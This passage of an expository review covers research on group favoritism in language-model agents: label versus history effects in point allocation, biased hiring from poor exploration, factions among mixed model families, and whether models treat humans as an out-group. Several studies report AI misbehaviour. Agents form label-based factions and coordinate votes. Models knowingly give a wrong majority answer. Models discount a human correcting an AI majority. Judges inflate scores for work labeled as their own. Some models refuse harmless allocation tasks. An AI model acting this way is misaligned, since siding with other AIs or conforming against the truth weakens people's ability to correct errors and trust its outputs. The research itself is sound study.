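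But Llama, Mistral and Gemma responded to the stronger prompt by complimenting almost everyone, in 98 to 99 percent of turns, which left hardly any room for a difference between the groups. These models seem to have interpreted the new prompt as an instruction to be as friendly as possible, and followed it. So the test shows that models can show favoritism without any talk of competition, but it doesn't rule out that they took the bare labels as a hint to favor their own group.

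Another possible explanation is that a model forms its own opinion of a group during the task. Models did this in experiments by Wu and colleagues, and newer and larger models did it more. But this can't fully explain Lee's results, because the Kappa agent complimented only one partner even though it trusted both equally.

The explanations overlap, because a model can only play a loyal Kappa if it has read about loyalty. But researchers could separate them better than they have so far. They could add another irrelevant fact to the prompt, such as each agent's seat number, in the same place and format as the group. If agents also favored partners with a similar seat number, the cause would be a tendency to use whatever the prompt mentions, rather than anything particular to groups. Researchers could also ask the model to predict what a Kappa would do without assigning it to the group, as St.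 Claire and Turner did with people in 1982. If the model predicted exactly the favoritism it showed as a Kappa, it might just be acting out its prediction.

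## Do language models respond to the label or to what the group has done?

The agents in Lee's 500-turn simulation saw both group labels and a summary of their past dealings, so either could have contributed to their favoritism. Chen separated the two by giving agents one without the other, testing fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small simulated societies.

### Separating the label from the history

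A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. Chen reshuffled the names for every society, and the agents knew each other only by codes from A1 to A8. For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one peer from its own group and one from the other. The program wrote each allocation, along with everyone's group, into the logs of the agents involved. By the end, an agent's log had about thirty entries of what it had given and received.

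Each agent then made a series of separate decisions, again dividing ten points between two candidates. Chen varied whether the prompt included the log and whether it gave the candidates' groups. The agent had no memory of its earlier answers, so Chen could compare its choices under two prompts that differed in only one respect.

Favoritism here means the points an agent gives the in-group candidate minus the points it gives the out-group candidate. Chen divides it into two parts:

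- The *cue effect* is favoritism with labels but no history, minus favoritism with neither.
- The *history effect* is favoritism with labels and history, minus favoritism with labels alone.

The main tests had two versions. In the free version, the agent had to give all ten points away. In the costly version, it could keep some. These are the results for one model, gpt-4.1-mini:

| | Cue effect | History effect | Sum |
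| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free version | 6.23 | 0.42 | 6.65 |
| Costly version | 1.84 | 3.77 | 5.61 |

In the free version, the label alone led the model to give about 8 points to its own group and 2 to the other, and ten rounds of history added almost nothing. In the costly version, the label's effect was less than 2 points, and the history's was about twice as large.

Chen attributes the small history effect in the free version to the label having already pushed favoritism close to its maximum. This explanation fits gpt-5.6-terra, which had a cue effect of 9.57 out of a possible 10, better than it fits gpt-4.1-mini, whose favoritism could still have risen by more than 3 points.

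Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time. With the original prompt, which included "you receive nothing either way", the agent gave all ten points to one candidate more than half the time. Without that sentence, it did so only 25 percent of the time, although it still couldn't keep anything. When it could keep points, it never gave all ten to one candidate. So the agent responded to how the prompt described the task as well as to the payoffs.

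Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a cue effect above 3 points in the free version. In the costly version, their cue effects fell to between 1.3 and 4.4 points, and their history effects were between 2.5 and 8.0 points. Each of the twelve had a larger history effect than cue effect. The history effect also grew with the number of rounds. It reached its limit after only two rounds in gpt-5.6-terra but was still changing after ten in gpt-4.1 and o3.

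### More biased or just more generous?

Counting points mixes up how much an agent gives with how unequally it divides what it gives. In the costly version, the models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a history. With a history, all but two of the OpenAI models kept between 0 and 2.8.

Suppose an agent with no history gives away four points, three to its own group and one to the other, so its favoritism is 2. After ten friendly rounds, it gives away all ten points, 7.5 to its own group and 2.5 to the other, so its favoritism is 5. By Chen's measure, the history effect is 3 points, although the agent still gives its own group three quarters of the points it gives away.

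This explains only part of the result for gpt-4.1-mini. Without a history, the model kept about four points, so a lead of 1.84 was about 31 percent of what it gave away. With a history, the lead was at least 56 percent of what it gave away. The history therefore made this model both more generous and more biased.

The result for gpt-5.6-terra is less clear. With a history, it gave all ten points to its own group. But if it gave away only two or three points without a history, nearly all of those must have gone to its own group too, which is plausible because the label alone had that effect on it in the free version. Its history effect of 7.75 points could then come mostly from giving away more points, rather than from favoring its own group more. Reporting the in-group's share of the points given away, along with the number of points, would show whether it did.

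### Histories written by the experimenter

A live history depends on how the agents happen to play, so Chen also wrote histories for them. Four of these were:

- *Self-favoring*: each group gives more to its own members.
- *Even-handed*: everyone splits the points 5/5.
- *Reversed*: the agent's own group gives more to the other group.
- *Individual against group*: each group favors itself, but the in-group candidate has always given the agent 0 to 2 points and the out-group candidate 8 to 10.

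The prompt didn't include the candidates' groups, but the agent could work them out from the log. The table shows the favoritism after each scripted history in the costly version, with the history effect from live play for comparison.

| Model | Live history effect | Self-favoring | Even-handed | Reversed | Individual against group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3.77 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
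| gpt-5.6-terra | 7.75 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.07 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.45 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.08 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

After an even-handed history, no model favored its own group by more than 1.6 points. After a reversed history, all eighteen favored the other group. Greater generosity can't explain the reversal, because it would increase a model's preference for its own group without turning it into a preference for the other group.

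When a candidate's own record conflicted with the group's, eleven of the OpenAI models followed the candidate's record and the four smallest followed the group's. Color and behavior also conflicted in the boat race, where the agents mostly followed color.

Showing the labels weakened the effect of the individual's record in the mid-sized models. When the agent had a record of the in-group candidate being stingy and the other being generous, visible labels raised favoritism from −1.6 to +0.5 for gpt-4.1 and from −1.3 to +1.4 for gpt-4o.

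### Fair among copies of themselves

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism after live play. Astra split the points 5/5 in 590 of 592 replies. A developer who ran only the live societies could reasonably conclude that group labels don't affect any of the three.

The models responded differently to the scripted histories. After a self-favoring history, Astra favored its own group by 5.61 points and Sonnet by 5.74, but Opus by only 0.83. Astra and Sonnet had been fair in live play partly because their partners were too. Every agent in a society ran on the same model and began by splitting evenly, so no agent saw any favoritism to respond to.

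Testing agents only with copies of themselves can therefore hide favoritism, just as it hid incompatible conventions in Hanabi. An Astra agent that joined a society of gpt-5.6-terra agents might soon show favoritism. Chen's scripted logs suggest this is likely, but a live society with both models would be a better test.

Opus favored the other group by 3.23 points when its own group had done so, but hardly favored its own group when its group had favored itself. Chen attributes this asymmetry to a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. The asymmetry also limits Chen's general explanation, because a model that simply copied its group would follow both histories to a similar degree.

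### Aliases, strangers and new labels

Even without labels, an agent can recognize a candidate by its code, so Chen gave the candidates new codes that did not appear in the log. When the labels were also missing, favoritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. This was expected, since the agent had no way to tell which candidate belonged to which group, but it is a useful check that nothing else in the prompt revealed the groups.

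Chen presents it as a correction to Lee, who had warned of a bias that standard audits miss. But Lee was warning about audits that look only at totals, not about favoritism that persists without labels.

Showing the labels but changing the codes gave the more informative result. In 11 of the 15 models, favoritism stayed within 0.4 points of its earlier level, and in the other four it changed by at most 1.4. The label was enough for these agents to apply what they had seen of the group to a candidate, even when they didn't know who the candidate was.

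Language models also applied a group's history to newcomers. Chen added a line to the log saying that two agents, one from each group, had joined and had not yet interacted with anyone. For gpt-4.1-mini, a history increased favoritism between these newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as the 3.77 for familiar peers.

In another experiment, with three groups, Chen changed the agent's label by writing a continuation in which it had joined a different group. The agent then divided points between two strangers, one from its old group and one from its new group. Fourteen of the 15 OpenAI models favored the new group, including gpt-5.6-terra by 9.8 points. These agents behaved as if the rule were to favor whoever shares their current label, which is closer to *help my color* than to *help red*.

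Some models, including o3 and Astra, kept rewarding former teammates who had treated them well, while others, including gpt-5.6-terra and the GPT-4 models, gave more points to their new group. On a questionnaire, gpt-5.6-terra, gpt-5.2 and o4-mini favored their old group 79 to 89 percent of the time, even though they gave their points to the new one.

### Conformity, repayment or attachment?

Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do and are not attached to the group itself. The reversed history is good evidence against a fixed preference for the in-group but weaker evidence for conformity, because an agent that repays generosity would often make the same choices.

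In the self-favoring history, the in-group members had given the agent the most, so the agent may have favored them as repayment. In the reversed history, the agent's own group gave more of its points to the other group, so the agent had less to repay. When Chen offered agents a free move to another group, few accepted, and those that stayed usually explained that their teammates had returned their support. As with Lee's agents, such explanations are weak evidence of how a model decided, but they fit repayment at least as well as conformity.

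Two more scripted histories help to separate these explanations. One contained only the agent's own past allocations, which favored its group. After seeing it, gpt-4.1-mini favored its group by 5.07 points and gpt-5.6-terra by 6.33. These agents seem to have been copying themselves, since they had no record of what others had given. The other history contained only what everyone else had done. Astra favored its group by 4.96 points after seeing others' allocations, but by only 0.23 after seeing its own. Chen calls Astra "a pure conformist", but a model that repays what it receives would also respond to others' behavior and ignore its own.

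The strangers hadn't given anybody anything, so an agent that favored one of them was not repaying that individual. It could have been repaying the stranger's group, which is close to how Yamagishi thinks people behave. A better test would show the agent only allocations between other agents, so that it saw a norm but had nothing to repay.

Whether the agents were attached to their groups depends partly on what attachment means. An attached person can still turn against a group that treats her badly, and social identity theory doesn't predict loyalty under all conditions. The cue effect also counts against the claim that agents favor their group only after watching it favor itself, because in the costly version most models gave their own group about two points more even when they had no history to conform to.

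### A prediction that failed

Chen used the conformity explanation to predict how agents would react to new situations. In one situation, two members of the agent's group mistreated it for five rounds while the rest went along with it. Chen then compared remedies. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, gpt-5.6-terra favored its group by 2.3 points if nobody had responded, 6.1 if the culprits had apologized, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them.

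Chen argues that the reprimand worked best because the agent learned from it what the group's norm was. But someone attached to a group would also be reassured to see the group take her side, so this result doesn't favor conformity over attachment as an explanation.

When a member won a prize and shared it with the group, what agents gave to the other members stayed within 0.15 points of its usual level in all but the two smallest models. This contradicted another of Chen's predictions, that an agent would treat the whole group better after seeing one member be generous. Sharing did change how agents treated the winner. When the winner had cheated, gpt-5.6-terra gave it 5.6 points if it shared the prize and nothing if it kept the prize.

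Chen suggests that one act changes a person's reputation, while agents learn a norm from repeated behavior. That explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact. Some models also had a simpler reason not to respond. After ten rounds, gpt-5.6-terra was already giving its own group all ten points, so a shared prize could not make it give more. The evidence against the prediction therefore comes from models such as gpt-4.1, which had room to give more.

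### How much depends on the wording

Chen reran the tests with four wordings of the prompt. In the free version, the cue effect varied by 3 to 5 points between wordings. Calling the groups "teams" raised the effect to its maximum of 10 for gpt-5.4 and gpt-5.6-terra.

The costly version gave steadier results for the stronger models, but not for gpt-4.1-mini. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the history effect fell from 3.77 to −0.10 for gpt-4.1-mini and from 2.45 to 0.58 for gpt-4o. The effect stayed above 2 points under every wording in only nine models, and Chen makes the strong claim about history only for those nine.

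Each result comes from only four to eight societies. Chen counts societies instead of agents because agents in the same society share a history and so are not independent. Eight societies can be enough to detect a large effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the history effect in gpt-4.1-mini ran from 2.95 to 4.59, well above zero. But the interval covers only variation between societies that used the same prompt. The plain-prose prompt produced an effect of −0.10, far outside that interval, so for this model the wording of the prompt added much more uncertainty than the number of societies.

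Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company and probably share much of their training, so their results are not fifteen independent confirmations.

### Models that know the experiment

A model trained on textbook accounts of the Bristol experiments may recognize the task and reproduce the published result because it has learned how subjects are expected to behave. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, tested whether six recent models could infer the aim of each study from its instructions. The models were right 65.2 percent of the time overall, and about 95 percent of the time for studies of bargaining and dividing money.

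*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* describes a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, that tests whether such knowledge changes how models respond. It includes Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people hear several others give the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never gave the majority's wrong answer when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it gave that answer 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment. Some of its replies included the correct length, followed by a statement that it was going along with the group.

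For minimal groups, the benchmark used either the original Klee and Kandinsky groups or groups with nonsense names and an explicit coin toss. Without an assigned personality, the model refused to divide the points at these rates:

| Groups | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Klee and Kandinsky | 14.4% | 23.8% |
| Nonsense names, coin toss | 19.4% | 10.0% |

Naming the experiment made refusals more common with the painters and less common with the invented groups. This may be because the name made it clearer that the invented groups were harmless fiction. With 160 trials per condition, each change is a little more than twice its standard error, so the pattern needs replication.

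Refusals distort the favoritism score because researchers can calculate it only from the answers they get. Suppose a model refuses 24 of 100 allocations, and in the other 76 its own group's average lead is 25 percent of the points. If it would have split the points evenly in the 24 cases it refused, the true average is 19 percent. If it would have given everything to its own group, the true average is 43 percent. When refusal rates differ between conditions, a difference in favoritism may reflect only which trials are missing. Refusals are easy to overlook, and the benchmark's software at first counted them as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the model had used curly ones.

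Chen argues that the reversed history addresses the concern about textbook knowledge, since a model reproducing the Bristol result would favor its own group whatever the log showed. This is a good argument about the history effect, but it doesn't apply to the cue effect, which comes from a prompt much like the original experiment. A model could also have learned that people tend to follow group norms, and be reproducing that pattern instead.

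### Biases from a model's own experience

A model can start treating groups differently without belonging to any of them or having anyone to copy. In a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2026, Wu and colleagues had language models play a hiring game. The model advised the mayor of a fictional city and filled 40 vacancies. For each one, it chose among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. It was then told whether the hire had succeeded, and earned a point if so. Every applicant had a 90 percent chance of success in every job, but the model wasn't told this.

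The jobs fell into four classes, with doctors and teachers in one, for example, and janitors and cashiers in another. Wu and colleagues used a stratification index to measure how strongly each group became tied to particular classes. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the groups. A group's entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the four classes, where *p* is the share of the group's hires in each class. The index is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly over the four classes, 1 if each group's hires are split equally between two classes, and 2 if each group's hires are all in one class.

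| Who made the hires | Stratification index |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Most advanced models tested, average | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above 0 because 40 hires rarely split evenly. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, divided the groups much more sharply than people did.

The pattern differed from run to run, so the models were not just reacting to the sound of the names. When Wu and colleagues asked for only one hire at a time, the models also showed no consistent link between groups and jobs. The bias came from too little exploration. If a model happens to hire a Tufa as its first doctor, the hire succeeds nine times out of ten, and the model goes on choosing Tufa doctors. It rarely tries the other groups, whose members would have done equally well. The boat-race agents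 missed the good teal rowers in much the same way.

When Wu and colleagues cut the chance of success to 10 percent, early choices usually failed and most models spread their hires more evenly. Task-relevant facts about the applicants also helped. In a version about resettling refugees, giving each person's age and education reduced the index by an average of 0.70, while giving hair color and tattoo shape reduced it by 0.42.

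Wu and colleagues also tried four groups that really differed. Each group had a 90 percent chance of success in its best class of job and a 75 percent chance in its worst. Afterwards, the two models tested named the best group for a job only 26 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. This is weaker evidence of poor exploration than it seems, because even a model that hired all four groups equally would see only two or three hires from each group in each class, too few to tell 90 percent from 75.

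The most effective remedy was a bonus for exploration. The prompt offered 1/(1 + *n*) extra points for each hire, where *n* is the number of people from that group already hired in that class of job. The first Tufa hired in a class earned one extra point, and the second earned half a point. With this bonus, almost every model had a lower index than both random choice and people who received the same bonus. Gemini was the exception and remained biased. Asking the models to be fair, or telling them that the city valued diversity, worked less well and less reliably.

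However, the bonus directly rewards spreading the groups across jobs, which is what the index measures. Its success shows that the models respond to a clear incentive, but it doesn't show that they judge the groups more accurately. When Wu and colleagues matched each group to a class of job that suited it, the same bonus led to fewer successful hires.

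## Do language models sort partners by model name, or into AIs and humans?

The Tufa and the Weki exist only in a prompt, but a deployed agent may see labels that refer to something real. Many systems now combine models from several companies, and an agent can learn from a system prompt, a message header or a partner's name that it is working with Qwen or GPT. It may also learn whether its partner is an AI or a person.

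These labels are harder to interpret than Blue and Gold because they can carry information about a partner. An agent that trusts a more capable model on a hard question may be practicing statistical discrimination. A model family's name can also help predict a partner's behavior, since copies of the same model often share habits, as Hanabi agents from the same training run did.

The effect of a model's reputation can look like self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Saraf and colleagues changed the author's name on blog posts before three commercial models judged them. The name Claude raised the scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude and Gemini may therefore have been applying the same opinion of the two models, even though Claude seemed to favor itself and Gemini seemed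 to mark itself down.

Giving a language model false names for its partners separates the effect of a name from the effect of a partner's behavior, but the names still have reputations. Researchers therefore also need to test labels without reputations, such as colors.

### Elections among mixed models

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, by Del Giudice and colleagues at Sapienza University of Rome, reports experiments with both controls. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five open-weight model families: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove one another until only a few were left. Every round, each agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed as a whole,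 and the prompt contained no instruction for agents to side with their own family.

The researchers ran each game 50 times per condition. Depending on the condition, agents saw either no family names, true ones or false ones. In the false-name condition, each agent also got a false name for itself. The researchers identified factions by which agents voted the same way after exchanging messages, then scored how closely these factions matched the labels. The score is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly.

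| What agents saw | What the clusters are compared with | Leader election | Exclusion game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colors | Colors shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

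The factions followed the names the agents saw, even when these were false. The two highest scores in the fourth row come from nine-agent groups with families of four, three and two. If everyone in such a group gets a false name, all the members of one family must get the same one, so the true and false groupings overlap. Colors also produced factions, so reputation isn't necessary for factions to form.

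When Del Giudice and colleagues asked the models which family they belonged to, they gave their false name 78 percent of the time and their true one 11 percent of the time. Writing style didn't cause the factions. Messages from a model's own family were slightly more predictable to it, with or without labels, but how readily it adopted a peer's vote depended on the label.

Showing true names also made the groups less effective. On average, they needed 30 percent more rounds and generated 55 percent more text, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. In a version with difficult science questions, where the elected leader's answer counted as the group's, success fell from 82 to 75 percent with nine agents and from 72 to 64 percent with twelve. But groups that elected nobody also counted as failures, so this drop doesn't show that true names led groups to choose more wrong answers.

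It is less clear that the agents were loyal to their groups. Agents that have to agree on a candidate with little information may use any visible label to coordinate their votes. One agent that ran on Qwen but was labeled Gemma campaigned for "a unified GPT front", which loyalty to its own label can't explain. In the exclusion game, the number of agents allowed to survive equaled the size of the smallest family, so "keep one family and remove the rest" was an obvious plan. That may be why the factions were stronger in that game. The prompt also told each agent "You WIN" if few enough agents remained, so an agent could reasonably have thought it had to survive to win.

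### Following a majority from the same family

An experiment with scripted partners avoids this problem because the model has nobody to coordinate with. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks ranged from comparing the lengths of lines to college science and logic puzzles. Each model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked it again in a new conversation that showed seven other "participants" all giving the same wrong answer, and measured how often it switched to that answer.

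With no labels, models switched 13.3 percent of the time. Labels changed the rate as follows:

| Division | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue or Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own model family or GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |

The models discounted outsiders more than they favored insiders. People showed larger effects in a 1990 experiment by Abrams and colleagues. Participants conformed in 32 percent of their answers when there were no groups, 58 percent when the majority belonged to their own group and 8 percent when it belonged to the other group.

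Soffer and colleagues attached false names in one sense, because no GPT model had given the answers labeled GPT. The same wrong answer appeared under every label, so the partners' behavior can't explain the differences. But the researchers always told the model its true family, and the other family was always GPT, so we can't tell from the result whether models distrust outsiders in general or GPT in particular. Distrust of outsiders is the more likely explanation, because GPT's reputation for skill should have made the models follow it more, and they gave outsiders' answers even less weight when the labels were Blue and Green. Researchers could test this directly by using other families as the outsiders, or by telling a Qwen model that it was a Llama.

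A label can also change how often a model follows its peers without placing the model in a group. When Soffer and colleagues described the peers as having a safety credential but said nothing about the model's own standing, the model followed an incorrect majority 19.6 percent of the time, compared with 6.2 percent when the peers lacked the credential.

Most of these effects became small when models explained their reasoning before answering. The rate without labels fell to 6.7 percent. The average rate across the three divisions was 8.1 percent with an in-group majority and 5.6 percent with an out-group majority, and neither differed significantly from the rate without labels. Only the colors still had a clear effect. The favoritism may therefore matter most in systems that use small models and skip reasoning to save money.

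### A taste for text written by models

A model can also favor text by other models without being told who wrote it. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked five models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The prompt never identified the author, and each pair appeared in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever option came first.

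These are the shares of choices that went to the item with the model-written description:

| Item | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

Comparing models with people helps test whether models prefer model-written descriptions simply because they are better. For products, people preferred the human text, so quality is unlikely to explain the models' preference. For papers and films, people often liked the model's text too, so the difference between models' and people's preferences is smaller. Only 13 people took part, six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough.

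Laurito and colleagues call this implicit discrimination against humans. It could seriously hurt a seller who can't afford a good model, but it isn't a preference for a labeled group, because a person who has a model write the advertisement gets the same advantage as an AI seller. The researchers also suggest that part of the effect may come from signs of a writer's social background, which are more common in human prose than in a model's.

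If models were sorting authors into "me" and "others", each should prefer its own text to that of other models. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalyzing the same data. The five models had both written and judged the texts, so he could measure whether each model chose its own text over the human's more often than the other models did, after adjusting for differences between writers and between judges. Across the three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human's at least 77 percent of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in whether models share one taste. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

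Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. Żatuchin cites a comparison of 20 models by Yang and colleagues, in which eight favored their own output and nine marked it down. He also cites several studies in which models favored answers from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Such a preference may come from familiarity, like the zebrafish's preference for the pigment they had grown up with. Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

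### What swapping the author labels would show

Adding author labels to the descriptions, and sometimes swapping the labels, would separate a preference for a style from a preference for a group. Swapping would change the choices of a judge that cares only about whether the label is "AI", but not those of a judge that cares only about style.

| Labels on the pair | Judge that likes model-written prose | Judge that favors authors labeled AI |
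| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Model's text | No preference |
| Correct | Model's text | Model's text |
| Exchanged | Model's text | Human's text |

Both judges make the same choice when the labels are correct. Laurito and colleagues showed no labels, so their results are evidence for the first kind of preference but can't show whether models also have the second.

Chae and colleagues swapped labels in a task that didn't involve writing style. Ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, they showed no overall preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

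The researchers then paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, one made by the judge itself and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection with a true label and with a false one. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged 4.9 and those labeled "another language model" averaged 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

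Here, the label mattered rather than the true author. But "your own" refers to an individual rather than a group, so a judge may have been standing by what it took to be its own earlier decision, as some of Chen's agents did when they copied their past allocations. Both labels also referred to language models, so the experiment didn't test how models treat people.

### Are humans an out-group?

A more direct test is to have a model divide points between an AI and a person. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) simulated the Bristol experiment with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. The matrices had two rows and 13 columns, and each agent's outcome depended on what others gave it, as in Bristol.

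The researchers used three kinds of matrix, which differed in how much the second recipient lost when the first gained. In all three, column 7 gave both recipients the same amount, and lower-numbered columns favored the first. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was from the agent's own group. The last three columns of the table show the average matrix column that agents chose.

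| Matrix | Payments in column 1 | Payments in column 7 | Both recipients in own group | Other group made up of agents | Other group made up of humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double-penalty | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Equal-penalty | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Half-penalty | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

Agents favored their own group over another group of agents in every matrix, most strongly where each point gained by their own group's recipient took the fewest points from the other recipient. The favoritism remained when Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the equal-penalty matrix, and it was absent when both recipients came from the same group, so it didn't come from always picking the recipient in the top row.

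The favoritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. This is fairly strong evidence against a general bias toward AIs, because the agents gave up nothing by their choices, and a bare label usually has its largest effect under that condition. Wang and colleagues think models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, although this restraint depended on the model believing its counterpart was human.

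However, the study tested only one model, and its profile described it as a student at a boarding school. The model may have treated its group as schoolmates rather than AIs. If so, the human condition didn't divide AIs from people. The study also didn't put humans in the model's own group, which would help show whether models treat people fairly or just ignore this particular division.

The best evidence that models side with AIs comes from Soffer and colleagues. The models they tested followed a wrong AI majority more often than a wrong human one. When one participant gave the correct answer against an AI majority, the models followed the majority 20.0 percent of the time if that participant was human and 16.9 percent if it was another AI. A person on a mixed team might therefore have trouble correcting an error that several AIs had made.

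But the gap between AI and human majorities was 5.6 points, smaller than the gap of 9.5 points between model families or 12.2 points between Blue and Green. The models also didn't follow humans significantly less than they followed unlabeled participants. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to take human input seriously may keep them from discounting humans as they usually discount an outgroup. They add that models may have assumed the unlabeled participants were human, which would make the two conditions nearly the same. Models may also expect AIs to be better at multiple-choice questions, which would be statistical discrimination. With reasoning, the rates were 8.1 percent for AI majorities and 7.4 percent for human ones.

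In literature, the bias runs the other way, in favor of humans. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and 13 AI models judged literary passages with correct or false author labels. When an AI's passage was labeled as human-written, the models chose it 34.3 percentage points more often, and people chose it 13.7 points more often. The original labels included details such as the name of a famous author, but the pattern was similar with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the label credited an "award-winning AI".

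A model could have both this bias and the taste that Laurito and colleagues found, and would then be most likely to choose an AI-written passage labeled as human. Models seem to apply different expectations to different tasks rather than a fixed loyalty to AIs. In these results, they divided points evenly with people, trusted AIs slightly more on exam questions and gave human authors more credit for literary style.

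Researchers could test this explanation by showing a model how often humans and AIs had been right on similar questions, then presenting the same answer as a human's in some trials and an AI's in others. A model that treated humans as an out-group would discount the answer when it was labeled as a human's, even if humans had the better record.
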